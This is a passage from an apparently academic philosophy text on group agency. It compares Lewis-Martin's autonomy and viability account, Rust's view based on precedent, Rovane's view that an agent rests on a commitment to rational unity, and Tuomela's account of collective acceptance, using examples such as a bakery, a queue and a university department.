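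Tomczyk argues that groups can be autonomous agents even though no group is alive. Relations between its members hold a group together, and in her view the group itself creates, maintains and controls these relations. Unlike cells, people can find out how the whole group is doing and change their behaviour in response. If a bakery's staff hear that sales are falling, they may look for new customers, or for new jobs. Language therefore helps keep a group going, along with the physical processes that keep its members alive.

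The sociologist Niklas Luhmann went further and took the components of social systems to be communications rather than people. On Tomczyk's account of his theory, a communication consists of information, its utterance and someone's understanding of it, and each communication gives rise to others. This avoids the objection that groups do not produce their members. But Mingers argued that Luhmann had not explained how communications arise from interactions between people, and Tomczyk agrees that conscious people must take part. She concludes that a group's living components are directly responsible for its being a source of action and having norms.

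Rust (2020), in *Institutions, Generic Agency, and the Agent-Exclusion Problem*, similarly objects that Luhmann explains closure in terms of communication and leaves out the flow of matter and energy. Institutions consist of people, who need both. Rust compares institutions to nervous systems, which depend on the organism's metabolism and also constrain it.

The fact that members are alive helps explain how a group can act, but it does not show that the group is autonomous, since the people waiting at a bus stop are as alive as the people in a bakery. The appeal to living members also conflicts with the activity version, which places the members' lives outside the closed network. On that version, if a group's goals come from its members' being alive, they come from outside the group, but Tomczyk needs them to come from within. She admits that pointing to living members does not solve Mingers's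 problems about self-production and boundaries.

Tomczyk also gives observers a larger part in drawing boundaries than is compatible with Lewis-Martin's argument. She follows Fred Cummins, who reconsidered the example of the cat that pulls her kitten close to warm it. If we treat the family as one system, the source of the kitten's movement is inside that system, and Cummins sees no reason to deny that the family is an agent. Closure provides a reason, because the mother can live without the kitten, although it cannot live without her. Their lives therefore do not form one closed network, even if an observer groups them together. If observers could choose the system, an agent's individuality would not be entirely its own doing, and the second premise of Lewis-Martin's argument would be false.

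### Norms that members did not make

Tomczyk borrows another example, the queue, from the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass. People who join a queue go to the back, and the people already in it can make them do so, although none of them has this power alone. Elder-Vass concludes that the queue has a causal power of its own, which comes from how its members are related. Tomczyk adds that the queue itself produces the norm its members follow. She thinks the same kind of influence on members supports the agency of more organised groups, though she does not claim that the queue is an agent, since it has no obvious goal.

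However, the norm is surely older than any particular queue. Most people learned to queue as children, and they bring the rule with them to the post office. Steiner and Stewart (2009) argue that a situation is social because of norms that exist before the individuals who follow them, are largely independent of those individuals, and come to them through their culture. Acting under such norms, which they call heteronomy, enables people as well as restricting them. Nobody could marry or hold a conversation without rules that other people had already established. A conversation works only if each person takes some interest in what the other is saying and tries to be understood. Steiner and Stewart therefore think that full autonomy in human beings requires heteronomy.

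Their view helps Lewis-Martin in one way. New employees take on roles and standards they had no say in, which is easier to understand if the group is more than an agreement among its present members. But many of these standards come from outside the group. A bakery takes its accounting rules from the law, and its language and money from the wider society. If all its norms were borrowed, it would be hard to say that its organisation was its own.

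Where a norm came from matters less, though, than what upholds it now. A cell inherits its DNA from another cell and is still autonomous. The accounting rules are an outside support, because courts and tax inspectors uphold them and they would survive if the bakery closed. The rule that Ann starts at four in the morning may also have been copied from another bakery, but it now lasts only as long as people at this bakery follow and enforce it. Following and enforcing the rule is an activity that can belong to a closed network, which may include many others like it.

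*Deflating Autonomy* objects to this way of thinking about social life. It argues that neither closure nor the joint making of meaning described by other enactive philosophers applies to most human cognition. It starts instead from the self-maintenance of every organism together with its surroundings, and describes how infants learn to connect their experience with artifacts, institutions and language. Its main target is a theory of cognition, so even if it is right, a company might still have a closed network of activities, but we could not infer this from the way people think and talk together.

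### Survival as the minimum

To be an agent, a group needs norms of its own as well as activities that support one another. In *The Normativity of Group Agents*, Lewis-Martin derives the most basic of these norms from viability, meaning what a group needs to continue in its present environment. He takes the idea from the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who held that an organism is normal only in relation to its surroundings. In Canguilhem's example, a black form of a grey butterfly was more vigorous but easier for birds to see against bark. The black form took over in industrial areas of England and Germany, where there were fewer birds.

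In the same way, a group's structure and surroundings together determine what it needs. A business has to cover its costs, and anything that takes it further from failure is good for it, such as a cheaper supplier or a successful campaign against a new regulation. This requires the adaptivity that Stapleton and Froese thought simple swarms lacked. Lewis-Martin leaves open whether a group itself can find anything meaningful, but its members can do so on its behalf. For example, an analyst reads customers' complaints because of what they mean for the business.

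Members can then add norms that have nothing to do with survival, which Lewis-Martin calls extra-minimal. A fast-food chain may close on Sundays because of its founders' religion, or a clothing company may pay more for ethically produced cloth. The group must stay viable, so it can't sacrifice too much for these norms. They are also under constant pressure, because dropping them would usually make the group safer. People carry out the group's norms for many reasons, including the duties of their positions, fear of poverty, and the expectations of friends and family. The division of labour also helps, because someone who performs one small task may not know what it contributes to.

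This explains some familiar corporate behaviour. Suppose a firm that promises to respect workers' rights moves production to a country that barely protects them. Herlinde Pauer-Studer counts the promise as part of the firm's identity, so on her account the firm has become less coherent. Lewis-Martin replies that the firm may be doing better than ever by the standard that determines whether it lasts. He concludes that we should always expect moral conditions inside a group to get worse unless its environment changes enough to prevent it. He therefore recommends new laws and strikes over appeals to managers' consciences.

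Lewis-Martin's conclusion is too strong. A firm can be so secure that more profit would barely affect its survival, and mistreating workers can endanger a firm if they leave or customers find out. Some groups also aim to come to an end. A campaign for a bypass that disbands because the road has opened has succeeded. In Lewis-Martin's terms, building the road would be an extra-minimal norm, which the group may pursue only within the limits of its own viability. But achieving this goal removes the campaign's reason to exist. He could say that the campaign was never a group agent, but he would need a reason other than its willingness to disband.

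### Precedent as an alternative

Rust (2023), in *Enactivist Social Ontology*, agrees that some institutions may be minimal agents, without human intentions, but he doubts that survival guides them. He contrasts two enactive approaches to minimal agency. In the first, which follows Jonas, an agent looks ahead to its own continuation. In the second, which Rust prefers for institutions, an agent's norms come from its past responses, so it acts well when it responds appropriately to precedent. Rust (2024) also grounds the norms of organisms in their history of responses.

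A court is the clearest example, because judges look at earlier decisions when they decide a new case, and they can decide it wrongly even when the court's survival is not at stake. Rust finds support in Ronald Dworkin's theory of law, which requires judges to treat past decisions as parts of a coherent whole and to continue it in the best way. A defender of the viability account can say that a court needs a reputation for consistency to survive, but the duty to follow precedent would then depend on its usefulness to the court, and judges do not treat it that way.

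Precedent also helps to answer what exactly a group must preserve, which the criterion of self-preservation leaves open. Lewis-Martin uses Netflix and Blockbuster to show that groups must change to last. Netflix survived the replacement of its central activity, posting DVDs, with streaming films, so its survival can't consist in continuing the same central activities. Rust (2024), in *Institutional Genidentity*, explains such cases by how each stage of an institution arises from the one before, as a hen develops from an egg that it does not resemble. A formal institution can change its rules through a procedure that also applies to itself. An informal one can change as people reinterpret the examples they use to define it. He argues that Roman marriage, which joined the property of elite families, and modern marriage for love can in this way be stages of one institution.

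However, marriage is a practice and not a group, and it does not hire staff or build bridges. Rust's theory covers both kinds of institution, and precedent seems to explain courts and customs better than businesses. A company that has always made its own cloth will often stop when imports become cheaper, and its managers are more likely to mention costs than tradition. Viability explains this better than precedent does. The two accounts can also be combined, since a court needs a budget and judges before it can follow precedent, and a company may keep its old practices whenever it can afford them.

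Rust is more cautious than Lewis-Martin about whether any groups are autonomous. In discussing his 2020 talk, he said it was unclear whether even one group had become an agent in its own right, and that most institutions, if not all, had not individuated themselves. Another participant suggested that an institution at any time need be nothing more than the people who realise it, and that its identity over time depends on the history that connects them. If so, the fourth premise of the argument for autonomous groups is false, and so is its conclusion.

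Rust's doubts do not refute Lewis-Martin, whose case depends on particular groups and the activities that sustain them. Precedent does not provide another way to draw a group's boundary, because a norm can pass from one institution to another without changing the boundary of either. Australian judges, for example, have often followed English decisions without becoming part of an English court.

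## Rovane: an agent exists where there is a commitment to rational unity

Carol Rovane, a philosopher at Columbia University, argues that an agent consists of the thoughts and actions that fall under a single commitment to rational unity. The agent extends exactly as far as that commitment does, so its boundary need not match a human body or a network of processes that keep one another going. Rovane bases this account on the standards by which a court deserves criticism for ignoring its own earlier decisions, even if nothing threatens its survival.

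Rovane began with the problem of personal identity. In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), she argued that philosophers since John Locke have been unable to settle whether being the same person depends on the mind or the body, because common sense supports both answers. Her theory allowed several human beings to form one person, and one human being to contain several persons. She worked out what this means for groups in *Group Agency and Individualism* (2014) and *Is group agency a social phenomenon?* (2017).

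### What rational unity requires

An agent has rational unity when its beliefs and values fit together and it acts on its overall judgment. In *Rationality and persons*, Rovane (2004) treats this as the one overarching requirement that rationality places on a person. An agent tries to meet it by meeting narrower requirements, and Rovane names three of them.

Consistency requires an agent to resolve conflicts among its beliefs. A bakery has a conflict to resolve if it hires staff because sales are rising and cancels flour orders because sales are falling. Closure requires an agent to accept what follows from its beliefs and values. If the bakery believes that its oven is unsafe and that nobody should use an unsafe oven, it ought to accept that nobody should use this one. (This is different from operational closure, which concerns processes that enable one another.) Transitivity requires an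 agent to rank its options without cycles. If the bakery prefers rye bread to white and white to brown, it ought to prefer rye to brown.

An agent deliberates to reach what Rovane calls an all-things-considered judgment about what it would be best to do. "All things" means only the agent's own beliefs and values. Rationality does not require you to reason from facts about which you have no view, or from your neighbour's commitments, unless your own commitments give you a reason to consider them. Ignoring your neighbour may be immoral, but it isn't necessarily irrational. If you start reasoning from one of your neighbour's beliefs, you have made that belief your own.

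### Why a commitment is not a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, as glass tends to break when it hits the floor. Functionalists usually treat beliefs and values as complicated dispositions. Rovane thinks this leaves out commitment, because people can be committed to something and regularly fail to act on it. They still have the commitment if they think they ought to live up to it and treat their failures as reasons to criticise themselves.

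A functionalist could suggest that a commitment is a desire about one's own desires. Harry Frankfurt, whose theory of free will Rovane discusses, called a creature a "wanton" if it acts on whatever desire moves it and doesn't care which. People who are not wantons sometimes want a particular desire to move them to act, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

Rovane tests the suggestion on herself. She never wants to attend political rallies, but she has sometimes wished for a desire strong enough to get her there. She also believes that people should do some worthwhile political activity, that rallies are only one kind, and that it is better, other things being equal, to choose an activity one doesn't dislike. Since she dislikes crowds, these views imply that she ought not to go. So her wish doesn't show that she is committed to attending rallies and fails every time. If she should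 criticise herself for anything, it is for continuing to wish that she wanted to go.

The example shows that a desire about one's desires does not automatically have authority over them. It doesn't rule out every functionalist account, and Rovane accepts that it may not convince everyone. Her own test also comes close to a disposition, since being prepared to criticise oneself is a kind of tendency. The functionalist would still have to explain why the self-criticism can be correct or mistaken. The test is practical for groups because we can look for signs of self-criticism, such as whether a committee changes a rule when somebody points out that it conflicts with another.

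### The argument for agents of different sizes

Rovane's argument has four premises:

1. Wherever there is an individual agent, there is a commitment to meeting the requirements of rationality.
2. Wherever there is such a commitment, there is an individual agent.
3. Nobody has this commitment just by having a human body, because it is a product of effort and will.
4. Human beings can make the effort within part of a life, within a whole life, or across several lives.

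If these are all true, an agent can be smaller than a human being, the same size, or larger.

Rovane regards the first premise as part of the concept of an agent. The second is its converse, which doesn't follow from it and so needs a separate argument. She supports it by asking what else an agent could need, such as a soul, a self or membership of a natural kind. Any such thing would have to be committed to rational unity. It would therefore have to understand which thoughts it was supposed to unify, and it could understand this only by having thoughts about them. The thoughts are therefore enough to explain the commitment, and the soul or other extra thing adds nothing.

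An enactive philosopher will object that a living body is not idle, because thinking stops without it. Rovane can reply with a distinction that the autonomous individuation account itself draws, between what a system needs and what it consists of. Di Paolo and Thompson accept that plants need the sun without counting the sun as part of the plant. Rovane can likewise accept that thoughts need living brains and deny that the brains are parts of the agent. The second premise is therefore harder to refute than it looks, at least for agents that reason.

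In support of the third premise, Rovane points out that a newborn baby has a body and perhaps a conscious point of view, but does not yet deliberate. Children start to deliberate when they take on projects that last longer than an impulse, such as building something or saving up to buy something. Each step then has to fit with what they have already done and what they still have to do. Projects that cover a whole life, such as a career or a family, come later, and some people never take them on.

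It may seem paradoxical that effort creates every agent, since somebody must make the effort. Rovane answers that human beings are born with the capacity to deliberate, and exercise it partly just because they can, as they do with walking and talking. They first recognise that two considerations bear on the same question, and an agent begins to form through steps like this. This answer removes the paradox only if thinking can occur before there is a thinker of the relevant kind. That is plausible for a small child, but hard to reconcile with her assumption elsewhere in the paper that every thought must belong to some agent.

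The fourth premise is about what people are able to do, and Rovane notes that it could be true even if no group agent had ever existed. The main reason to doubt it is that a group has no shared consciousness and has to reason by talking. She replies that reasoning aloud and reasoning silently are efforts towards the same result. It also matters little that a group cannot move a body directly, as a person raises an arm. Someone who decides to give a paper at a conference next January relies on remembering the decision and still regarding it as a reason then. Colleagues can coordinate their actions in the same way.

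### Where the boundary runs

Rovane draws an agent's boundary around beliefs, values and intentions, together with the reasoning and actions that proceed from them. They belong to one agent if they form a common basis for deliberation, and the reason for combining them is a unifying project, one that requires coordinated thought and effort. A group agent literally occupies more space than a single person's thoughts do, because its thoughts are in several brains.

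Rovane's main example is the Columbia philosophy department reviewing the requirements of its doctoral programme. Some members wanted two foreign languages, some wanted one, some wanted a serious logic requirement, and others wanted no examinations except the defence of the dissertation. They could have voted on each proposal, but if a student had then asked why she had to learn German, the only honest answer would have been that most of the professors had voted for it, for various reasons.

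Rovane recommends instead that the members pool everything they consider relevant and work out what it implies as a whole. For example, students need to read philosophy that isn't in English, but a language certificate is of little use without real proficiency, and gaining proficiency takes time away from philosophy. If the department concludes from this that only a high standard is worth requiring, it then has to ask whether the same reasoning applies to logic. Rovane would have required only the dissertation, but in the meeting she had to help weigh considerations that she would have set aside if the decision had been hers alone.

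She finds the same method in the Manhattan Project. General Groves wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security reasons, but Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they had to share their results to make progress. He also told them not to come to joint meetings with conclusions they wanted to defend. The scientists only had to work out together what all the findings meant, and did not have to agree with every finding beforehand.

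On this account, part of the thinking that goes on in Rovane's brain during a meeting belongs to the department. That part includes her views on the department's language requirement but not her plans for the weekend. The version of the autonomous individuation account that treats activities as a group's parts gives a similar result, since Ann's baking belongs to the bakery and her singing does not. Neither account makes whole persons parts of a group. They differ over the bakery's ovens, because an oven's heating the bread could belong to a closed network of processes but not to a body of thoughts and intentional actions.

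In a review that shares the title of Rovane's book, *The Bounds of Agency*, Bayne (2000) objects that this way of drawing the boundary is circular. According to the book, a thought is mine if it belongs to my rational point of view, and it belongs there if I ought to take it into account when I deliberate. But I only need to resolve conflicts within my own point of view, not my disagreements with you, so I have to know which thoughts are mine before I can tell which ones I ought to take into account.

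In the later papers, a person or group determines which thoughts belong to the point of view by actively taking up certain considerations together for the sake of a project. The obligation to reconcile those thoughts comes afterwards, which removes the circularity but makes the boundary easy to manipulate. Suppose Ann knows there are nuts in the bakery's flour, and the managers who write the labels deliberately avoid asking her. If a belief belongs to the bakery only once the bakery has taken it up, the bakery has no inconsistency to resolve when it labels the bread nut-free.

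Rovane can avoid this result because she also requires the department to consider all of its members' thoughts that bear on the question. By that standard, Ann's knowledge counts. But we can apply this standard only if we already know who the members are.

Bayne also points out that many experiences, such as a tune running through someone's head, play no part in deliberation, so on Rovane's account they seem to belong to nobody. This is a serious problem for a theory of persons, but a smaller one for a theory of agents. Rovane distinguishes the point of view from which we deliberate from the one from which we have conscious experiences. The tune can belong to a human being's consciousness without being part of any agent, just as a white blood cell can be in a cow without playing a part in the cow's decision to walk to the pond.

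### Rational fragmentation

If some of a professor's thoughts belong to her department, the rest do not make up a whole human life. The agent that plans her holidays and writes her books is therefore slightly smaller than a human being. Rovane calls this division rational fragmentation, and she thinks that taking part in a group agent usually causes it.

Rovane does not regard fragmentation as a failure of rationality. Each agent can be perfectly consistent internally, and neither is committed to being consistent with the other. Fragmentation can also occur without a group agent. Rovane describes a girl from a very traditional immigrant family who attends an elite high school in New York. The girl reasons from one set of considerations at home and another at school. Rovane thinks that if neither her parents nor her teachers could engage with both sets at once, there may be two agents, even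 though the two share many beliefs.

Christine Korsgaard, who also thinks that agents make themselves through their own activity, holds that each human being must be a single agent because it has only one body to act with. Rovane replies with a case described by Thomas Nagel. Surgeons sometimes cut the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, and the patient soon regains normal coordination. Even when an experimenter shows different things to each half, the patient automatically tries to coordinate, without considering whether the effort is worth making. Other animals also coordinate their movements without a commitment to rational unity. Having one body therefore explains why a person doesn't walk in two directions at once, but not why all their values should fit together.

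Rovane allows only one clear exception to fragmentation, which comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's political theory. Rousseau's citizens form a common will only to protect each citizen's life and liberty. Every citizen already has this aim, so pursuing it together does not divide anyone. Most groups are different. An orchestra, for example, plays music because the music is worth playing, not just to serve its players' separate ends.

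However, Rovane's explanation of why she takes part in department meetings makes fragmentation less convincing. She believes that it is better for the department to exist than not, and that it should reason rather than vote or obey one member. These are her personal reasons for contributing her thinking to it. If her child fell ill on the day of a meeting, she would have to weigh one against the other, and she could hardly do this unless both mattered from a single point of view.

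Rovane could reply that in such cases the smaller agent is deciding how to treat the department, which is a separate agent. She compares this to a parent who has reason to help a child master ballet but no reason to master it herself. This reply works well for aims but less well for actions, because the parent doesn't dance, whereas the professor does do the thinking in the meeting.

### The criticism of List and Pettit

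Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in a 2011 book that group agents are real and that facts about them do not reduce to facts about their members' psychology. They also hold that human beings are natural persons, who remain individual agents whatever groups they join. Rovane thinks these two positions are incompatible.

Part of her criticism concerns voting, which List and Pettit know can make a group inconsistent even when all its members are consistent. Suppose three partners in the bakery agree to open a second shop if and only if there is enough demand and they can borrow the money.

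| | Enough demand? | Can we borrow? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partner 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Partner 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each row except the last is consistent with the agreement. The majority accepts both conditions for opening the shop but rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and it can also arise when a panel of judges votes. Kenneth Arrow showed that preferences raise a similar problem. If one partner ranks rye above white above brown, another white above brown above rye, and the third brown above rye above white, then two out of three prefer rye to white, two prefer white to brown, and two prefer brown to rye.

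List and Pettit suggest remedies such as straw polls, or voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them. In the example, the partners would then open the shop even though two of the three had voted against it. Rovane doubts that these remedies are enough. People who vote the same way often have different reasons, which will lead them to vote differently on the next question. The problem disappears if the group records its reasons and treats them as binding on later decisions, but in her view the group is then deliberating and no longer merely adding up its members' opinions.

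Her deeper criticism concerns natural persons. If every member always remains a complete agent, every thought of the group's is also some member's thought. Rovane concludes that the group's reasoning would then belong both to many agents and to one, and she finds it hard to see how it could. List and Pettit reject the alternative suggested by Elizabeth Anderson, that one human being may have several identities, and call it "little short of comic" to suppose that these have voices of their own. Rovane calls this nervous laughter at a conclusion that their own arguments support.

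Rovane is right that ridicule is no argument, but List and Pettit could give a better reply. A professor can judge that a high language standard is best given everything the department has pooled, and also that she would have no language requirement if it were up to her. These judgments are about different questions, so one agent can hold both without conflict. If so, the department can have a point of view that differs from each professor's without dividing any of them. Rovane's claim that groups can reason as one doesn't depend on fragmentation and is easier to accept without it.

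The dispute has political consequences. List and Pettit want people to design groups that do not dominate their members. Rovane replies that all agents are artificial, so human beings can't have a special claim to rights on the ground that they are natural. The usual liberal arguments imply that any agent that can understand and claim rights, including a corporation, ought to have them. She dislikes this consequence, and thinks anyone who wants to protect agents of human size must argue that the lives such agents make possible are worth more than the alternatives.

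### Does agency require a mind?

Lewis-Martin objects that Rovane models all agents on human beings. Beliefs, values and commitments are mental, but a plant turns towards a window and an amoeba pursues its own survival without any beliefs. Ants and bees probably form group agents too. If agency is possible without a mind, a commitment to rational unity can't be what makes something an agent.

Rovane limits her earlier discussion to reflective rational agency, in which an agent deliberates and makes choices from a point of view, so an amoeba falls outside it. A few sentences in her 2017 paper read as if she were defining agency in general, and this objection would refute that definition. The objection shows that her account can't supply the individuality criterion for all agents, which has to apply to bacteria as well as universities, but it doesn't settle whether she is right about agents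 that reason.

Lewis-Martin also suspects Rovane of the coupling-constitution fallacy, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa's name for inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are causally connected. For example, a pencil helps someone do long division, but it doesn't follow that the pencil is part of the person's mind. Thinking probably has a lot of influence on human action, and Lewis-Martin suggests that Rovane may have inferred from this that thinking is part of what agency is.

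In her published argument, Rovane begins with what it means to be a rational agent, then argues that a soul or self would add nothing to a suitably related body of thoughts. Someone could reject either step, but neither infers constitution from causation. An enactive philosopher who accused her of that inference would also risk facing the same charge. Self-maintenance obviously helps to cause what organisms do, but Lewis-Martin needs a further argument that it makes them individuals. He bases one on the claim that agents must draw their own boundaries, and Rovane's further argument deserves consideration too.

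### Whether the group's beliefs are literal

According to Lewis-Martin, Rovane faces a dilemma when she attributes beliefs and commitments to groups. If she means this literally, she credits groups with mental capacities that they almost certainly lack. Members may form beliefs on a group's behalf, but those beliefs are the members' own. If she means it metaphorically, she needs to explain what the metaphors stand for, and he thinks the enactive theory would explain this better.

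Rovane would choose the literal reading and deny that it requires a separate group mind or any consciousness beyond the members' own. The department's thoughts occur in its professors' brains, and they are the department's because of the deliberation they contribute to. Lewis-Martin could compare the professors to a lawyer, who reasons on a client's behalf without her thoughts becoming the client's. But the client is a separate person who can accept or reject the lawyer's advice. A department has no such person to decide for it, so only the professors' joint reasoning could explain its decision.

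This is a good defence of the claim that a small group can have reasons of its own. It doesn't establish Rovane's stronger claim that the professors' contributions are literally not theirs, and it works only for groups that reason together. In a company where each department follows its own targets and nobody compares the results, there may be no joint reasoning for a belief to belong to. Lewis-Martin's dilemma is more serious for such a company.

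### Members and interested outsiders

Lewis-Martin's last objection bears most directly on the boundary between an agent and its environment. He takes Rovane's *What is an agent* (2004) to describe commitment to a group in terms of a person's conscious choices or feelings about what the group does. People outside a group can have such feelings too. Someone who urges friends to vote for a political party may care about it more than the clerk who keeps its accounts. If caring determines membership, Rovane's view counts the supporter as part of the party and perhaps excludes the clerk.

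In the 2014 and 2017 papers, however, the commitment that creates an agent is a commitment to achieve rational unity within a particular body of thoughts, not loyalty to a group. The supporter's beliefs are outside the party's point of view, and the party has no rational obligation to reconcile its policies with them. If it adopted one of her arguments at a policy meeting, it would have to make the rest of its programme consistent with that argument. But the argument would then be the party's own, and she would still be an outsider. The ballet example supports the same conclusion, since a supporter can promote the party's aims without deliberating from its point of view.

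Rovane can therefore exclude interested outsiders, so Lewis-Martin's objection fails as stated. A related problem is why the philosophy department, when it pools its members' thoughts about the language requirement, does not have to include those of its doctoral students, who know a good deal about the subject. Rovane can answer that the department has not undertaken to reason from them. But then the boundary depends on whose thoughts the department undertakes to consider, and the managers who avoid asking Ann about the nuts can give the same answer.

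The clerk is also a problem for Rovane's account. Keeping accounts is an intentional activity, so it could proceed from the party's point of view, but the clerk may do it only for the wages and know nothing about the party's reasons. On the autonomous individuation account, the bookkeeping belongs to the party if it and the party's other activities sustain each other, whatever the clerk has in mind. But that account has trouble excluding customers, whose buying supports a business in the same way. Rovane's account excludes them more easily, because a customer deciding whether to buy a loaf doesn't normally deliberate from the bakery's point of view.

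### Why an agent has to answer for its inconsistencies

Suppose a manufacturer tells its investors that its washing machines last fifteen years, and tells customers whose machines have broken that no machine lasts longer than five. Both statements are good for business, but something has gone wrong, and it seems reasonable to ask the company which one it believes.

Rovane can explain why, because an agent committed to rational unity has accepted a standard that its conflicting statements fail to meet. Rovane points out that we can ask such an agent for its reasons even when it acted without deliberating or against its own better judgment, because it is committed to doing better. Critics who point out the contradiction are appealing to a standard the company already accepts, and the company can respond by correcting itself or arguing back.

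Autonomy does not provide this explanation. A closed network of precarious processes can fail by ceasing to sustain itself, and Lewis-Martin derives a group's most basic norms from what it needs to continue. By that standard, the manufacturer's only mistake would be getting caught. Lewis-Martin could add that a group may adopt consistency as an extra-minimal norm, one that goes beyond survival. But then the company would have to answer for contradicting itself only if it had adopted that norm, and adopting it looks very much like making Rovane's commitment. It would not help to say that consistency is generally useful for survival, because in this case the contradiction benefits the company.

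A drawback of Rovane's explanation is that a company that has never tried to reconcile what its departments say does not count as an agent, so it is not answerable for anything. She says that her account is not a realistic model of how very large groups make decisions, and that the further a group departs from this model, the weaker the grounds for calling it an agent. The chemical company that polluted a river for thirty years might escape responsibility because nobody in it ever put the relevant facts together. In such a case, the autonomous individuation account can still identify a system that needs reorganising.

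The two accounts are easier to combine if an organised group can acquire the capacity for commitment. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes people organising themselves to pursue shared goals, with an authorised spokesperson or an agreed way of constructing a common voice, so that the group can make and honour commitments. Pettit still treats this capacity as an element of group agency, whereas Lewis-Martin would allow a group to be an agent without it. On Lewis-Martin's view, a court could order the chemical company to change its procedures whether or not the company had a common voice. The court could reasonably demand that the company explain itself only if the company had some way of bringing its reasons together.

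## Tuomela and joint commitment: a group exists through what its members accept

According to the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela, a group's reasons are those its members accept as the group's, and a group agent exists because its members construct it through this acceptance. Like Rovane, he bases group agency on commitment, but the members commit to shared aims rather than to rational unity. This requires less of them, since they can settle the group's aims by vote or compromise without pooling all their reasons.

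### We-intentions

In *Who Is Afraid of Group Agents and Group Minds?*, Tuomela (2013) distinguishes two ways of thinking, the I-mode and the we-mode. Someone in the I-mode asks "What should I do?" and may still decide to help a group, while someone in the we-mode asks "What should we do?" and acts on the answer as a group member. Suppose Ann stays after choir practice to stack chairs. She is in the I-mode if she does it because she likes being helpful, and in the we-mode if she does it because the choir has promised to leave the hall tidy and this is her share of the work.

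A we-intention is one person's part in a joint intention. If Ann and Ben jointly intend to carry a table out of the bakery, each intends to take part in their carrying it together, they are collectively committed to doing so, and each knows all this about the other. Tuomela also expresses the relation as a formula. For two people and a single action, it amounts to

J ↔ W₁ ∧ W₂ ∧ M(W₁ ∧ W₂)

where J means that the two jointly intend the action, W₁ and W₂ mean that the first and the second person we-intend it, and M means that they mutually believe what follows in brackets. He warns that the formula is correct but misleading, because it seems to build the joint intention out of two separate states. In fact, each we-intention already presupposes the joint one. If Ben has no intention of helping, Ann can't have a we-intention to carry the table with him, although she may mistakenly think she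 has. Tuomela accepts that this is circular. He treats joint intention as a basic notion, which he can clarify but cannot break down into individual states of mind without mentioning a group.

To act fully in the we-mode, members must act for a reason that the group gives them, be collectively committed to the group's aims, and be "in the same boat". Hindriks (2017), in *Group Agents and Social Institutions*, illustrates the last condition with a film club whose outing succeeds for one member only if it succeeds for all of them. Tuomela models the three conditions on a single person, who acts for reasons, is committed to doing what she intends, and coordinates her limbs.

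### The ethos and collective acceptance

Tuomela calls a group's constitutive goals, beliefs, standards and norms its ethos. A choir's ethos might be to sing unaccompanied music and give two concerts a year. In *Social Ontology* (2013), he says that people collectively accept something as true or correct for the group when they come to share a we-mode attitude towards it, in a way that involves explicit or implicit agreement. Such acceptance resembles opening a meeting by declaring it open. It differs from private belief, so a chorister who would love to sing with a piano can still accept the choir's rule against it, and she ought to follow that rule when she acts as a member.

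Tuomela's definition of a we-mode group has three conditions:

1. The group has accepted an ethos and is committed to it, which requires a substantial number of members to have collectively accepted it as their group's.
2. Every member ought to accept the ethos as a member, at least partly because the group has accepted it.
3. The members mutually believe that the first two conditions hold.

The definition does not require every member to accept the ethos. A few choristers may never have thought about it, but they still ought to accept it.

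A reviewer of *Social Ontology* objects that even an implicit agreement is a kind of promise and so presupposes the sort of norms Tuomela wants to explain. This is a serious problem for a theory of how social norms first arose, but it matters less for deciding what belongs to a particular choir, because its members already know how to make agreements.

### Partly fictitious, causally real

Tuomela calls a chorister's intentions intrinsic because they depend on her own brain and psychology, and a group's intentions extrinsic because they exist only through people, mainly the members, who attribute them to the group. He points out that groups do not blush when they are ashamed. He compares members to actors, who take their characters' aims from a script but use their own minds to play the part.

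In his *Response to Michael Schmitz's paper*, Tuomela explains that only a group agent's intentional features, such as its wants and beliefs, are fictitious. The group agent is fundamentally a structure of positions, each with tasks and rights. An organisation cannot act while all its positions are vacant, but once people fill them, it can cause things to happen through those people. For example, a bank's desire to lend more may be fictitious, but its clerks still approve more loans, and families move house as a result.

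In *What is a mode account of collective intentionality?*, Schmitz argued that Apple's having plans just means that individuals have those plans in their roles as its officers. He thought that a group with fictitious intentions could not cause anything by intending it. Tuomela replied that the attitudes members attribute to a group help to explain what they do as members. The reviewer of Tuomela's book makes the related point that if a person's intentions are real mental states and a group's are only constructions, the group's are arguably not intentions at all. Tuomela could concede this and keep his causal claim, just as we can use a script to explain what happens on stage while denying that the script has a mind.

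Unlike the desk, a group that exists through its members' acceptance need not depend on an outside observer for its individuality. Whether choristers have accepted an ethos is a fact that a visiting sociologist could get wrong. The regress that Barandiaran and colleagues described also ends with the members, who are individuals in their own right. However, Tuomela says that two people painting a house form a group because they "(and others)" take them to, which gives outsiders a part in making the group. To keep the boundary independent of observers, he would have to drop "(and others)" from his account.

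### Who belongs, and how membership changes

On Tuomela's account, the people inside a group are those who hold positions in it and ought to act on its ethos. Customers hold no position in the bakery and have no duty to further its aims, so they are outside. A supporter of a political party is also outside, however much she shares its goals. A clerk who keeps the party's accounts only for the wages is inside, because he holds a position. Tuomela's account draws these lines more easily than Rovane's or Lewis-Martin's.

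Some people act for an organisation without belonging to it, such as lawyers and lorry drivers hired for a particular task, whom Tuomela likens to tools. Shareholders are at the core of an ordinary company because they have the final say over its ethos. Oddly, this places someone who inherits a few shares and never reads the company's letters closer to its core than its chief engineer.

A group can survive a complete change of members. In one of Tuomela's examples, some friends form a group to go to the opera once a month if there is something worth seeing. At first, the group's aim is what each of them already wants. Then they admit newcomers with different tastes and have to vote, and everyone goes to whichever opera wins. The group persists because its members still accept the aim of going together, and it could continue after all the founders had left. The same people can also form several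 groups with different aims. If every baker in Ann's bakery joined her choir, the bakery and the choir would still be separate groups.

Changes to the ethos are harder to accommodate. Tuomela allows members to revise it by collective decision, but if the ethos makes the group what it is, something else has to connect the group before and after the revision. When Netflix moved from posting DVDs to streaming films, it became a new group if its ethos was to post DVDs, but remained the same group if its ethos was to bring films into people's homes. Members may never have agreed on either description. Rust's idea of a procedure that can change itself would help, but it would make the group's identity depend on how members decide rather than on what they accept.

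### Gilbert's joint commitment

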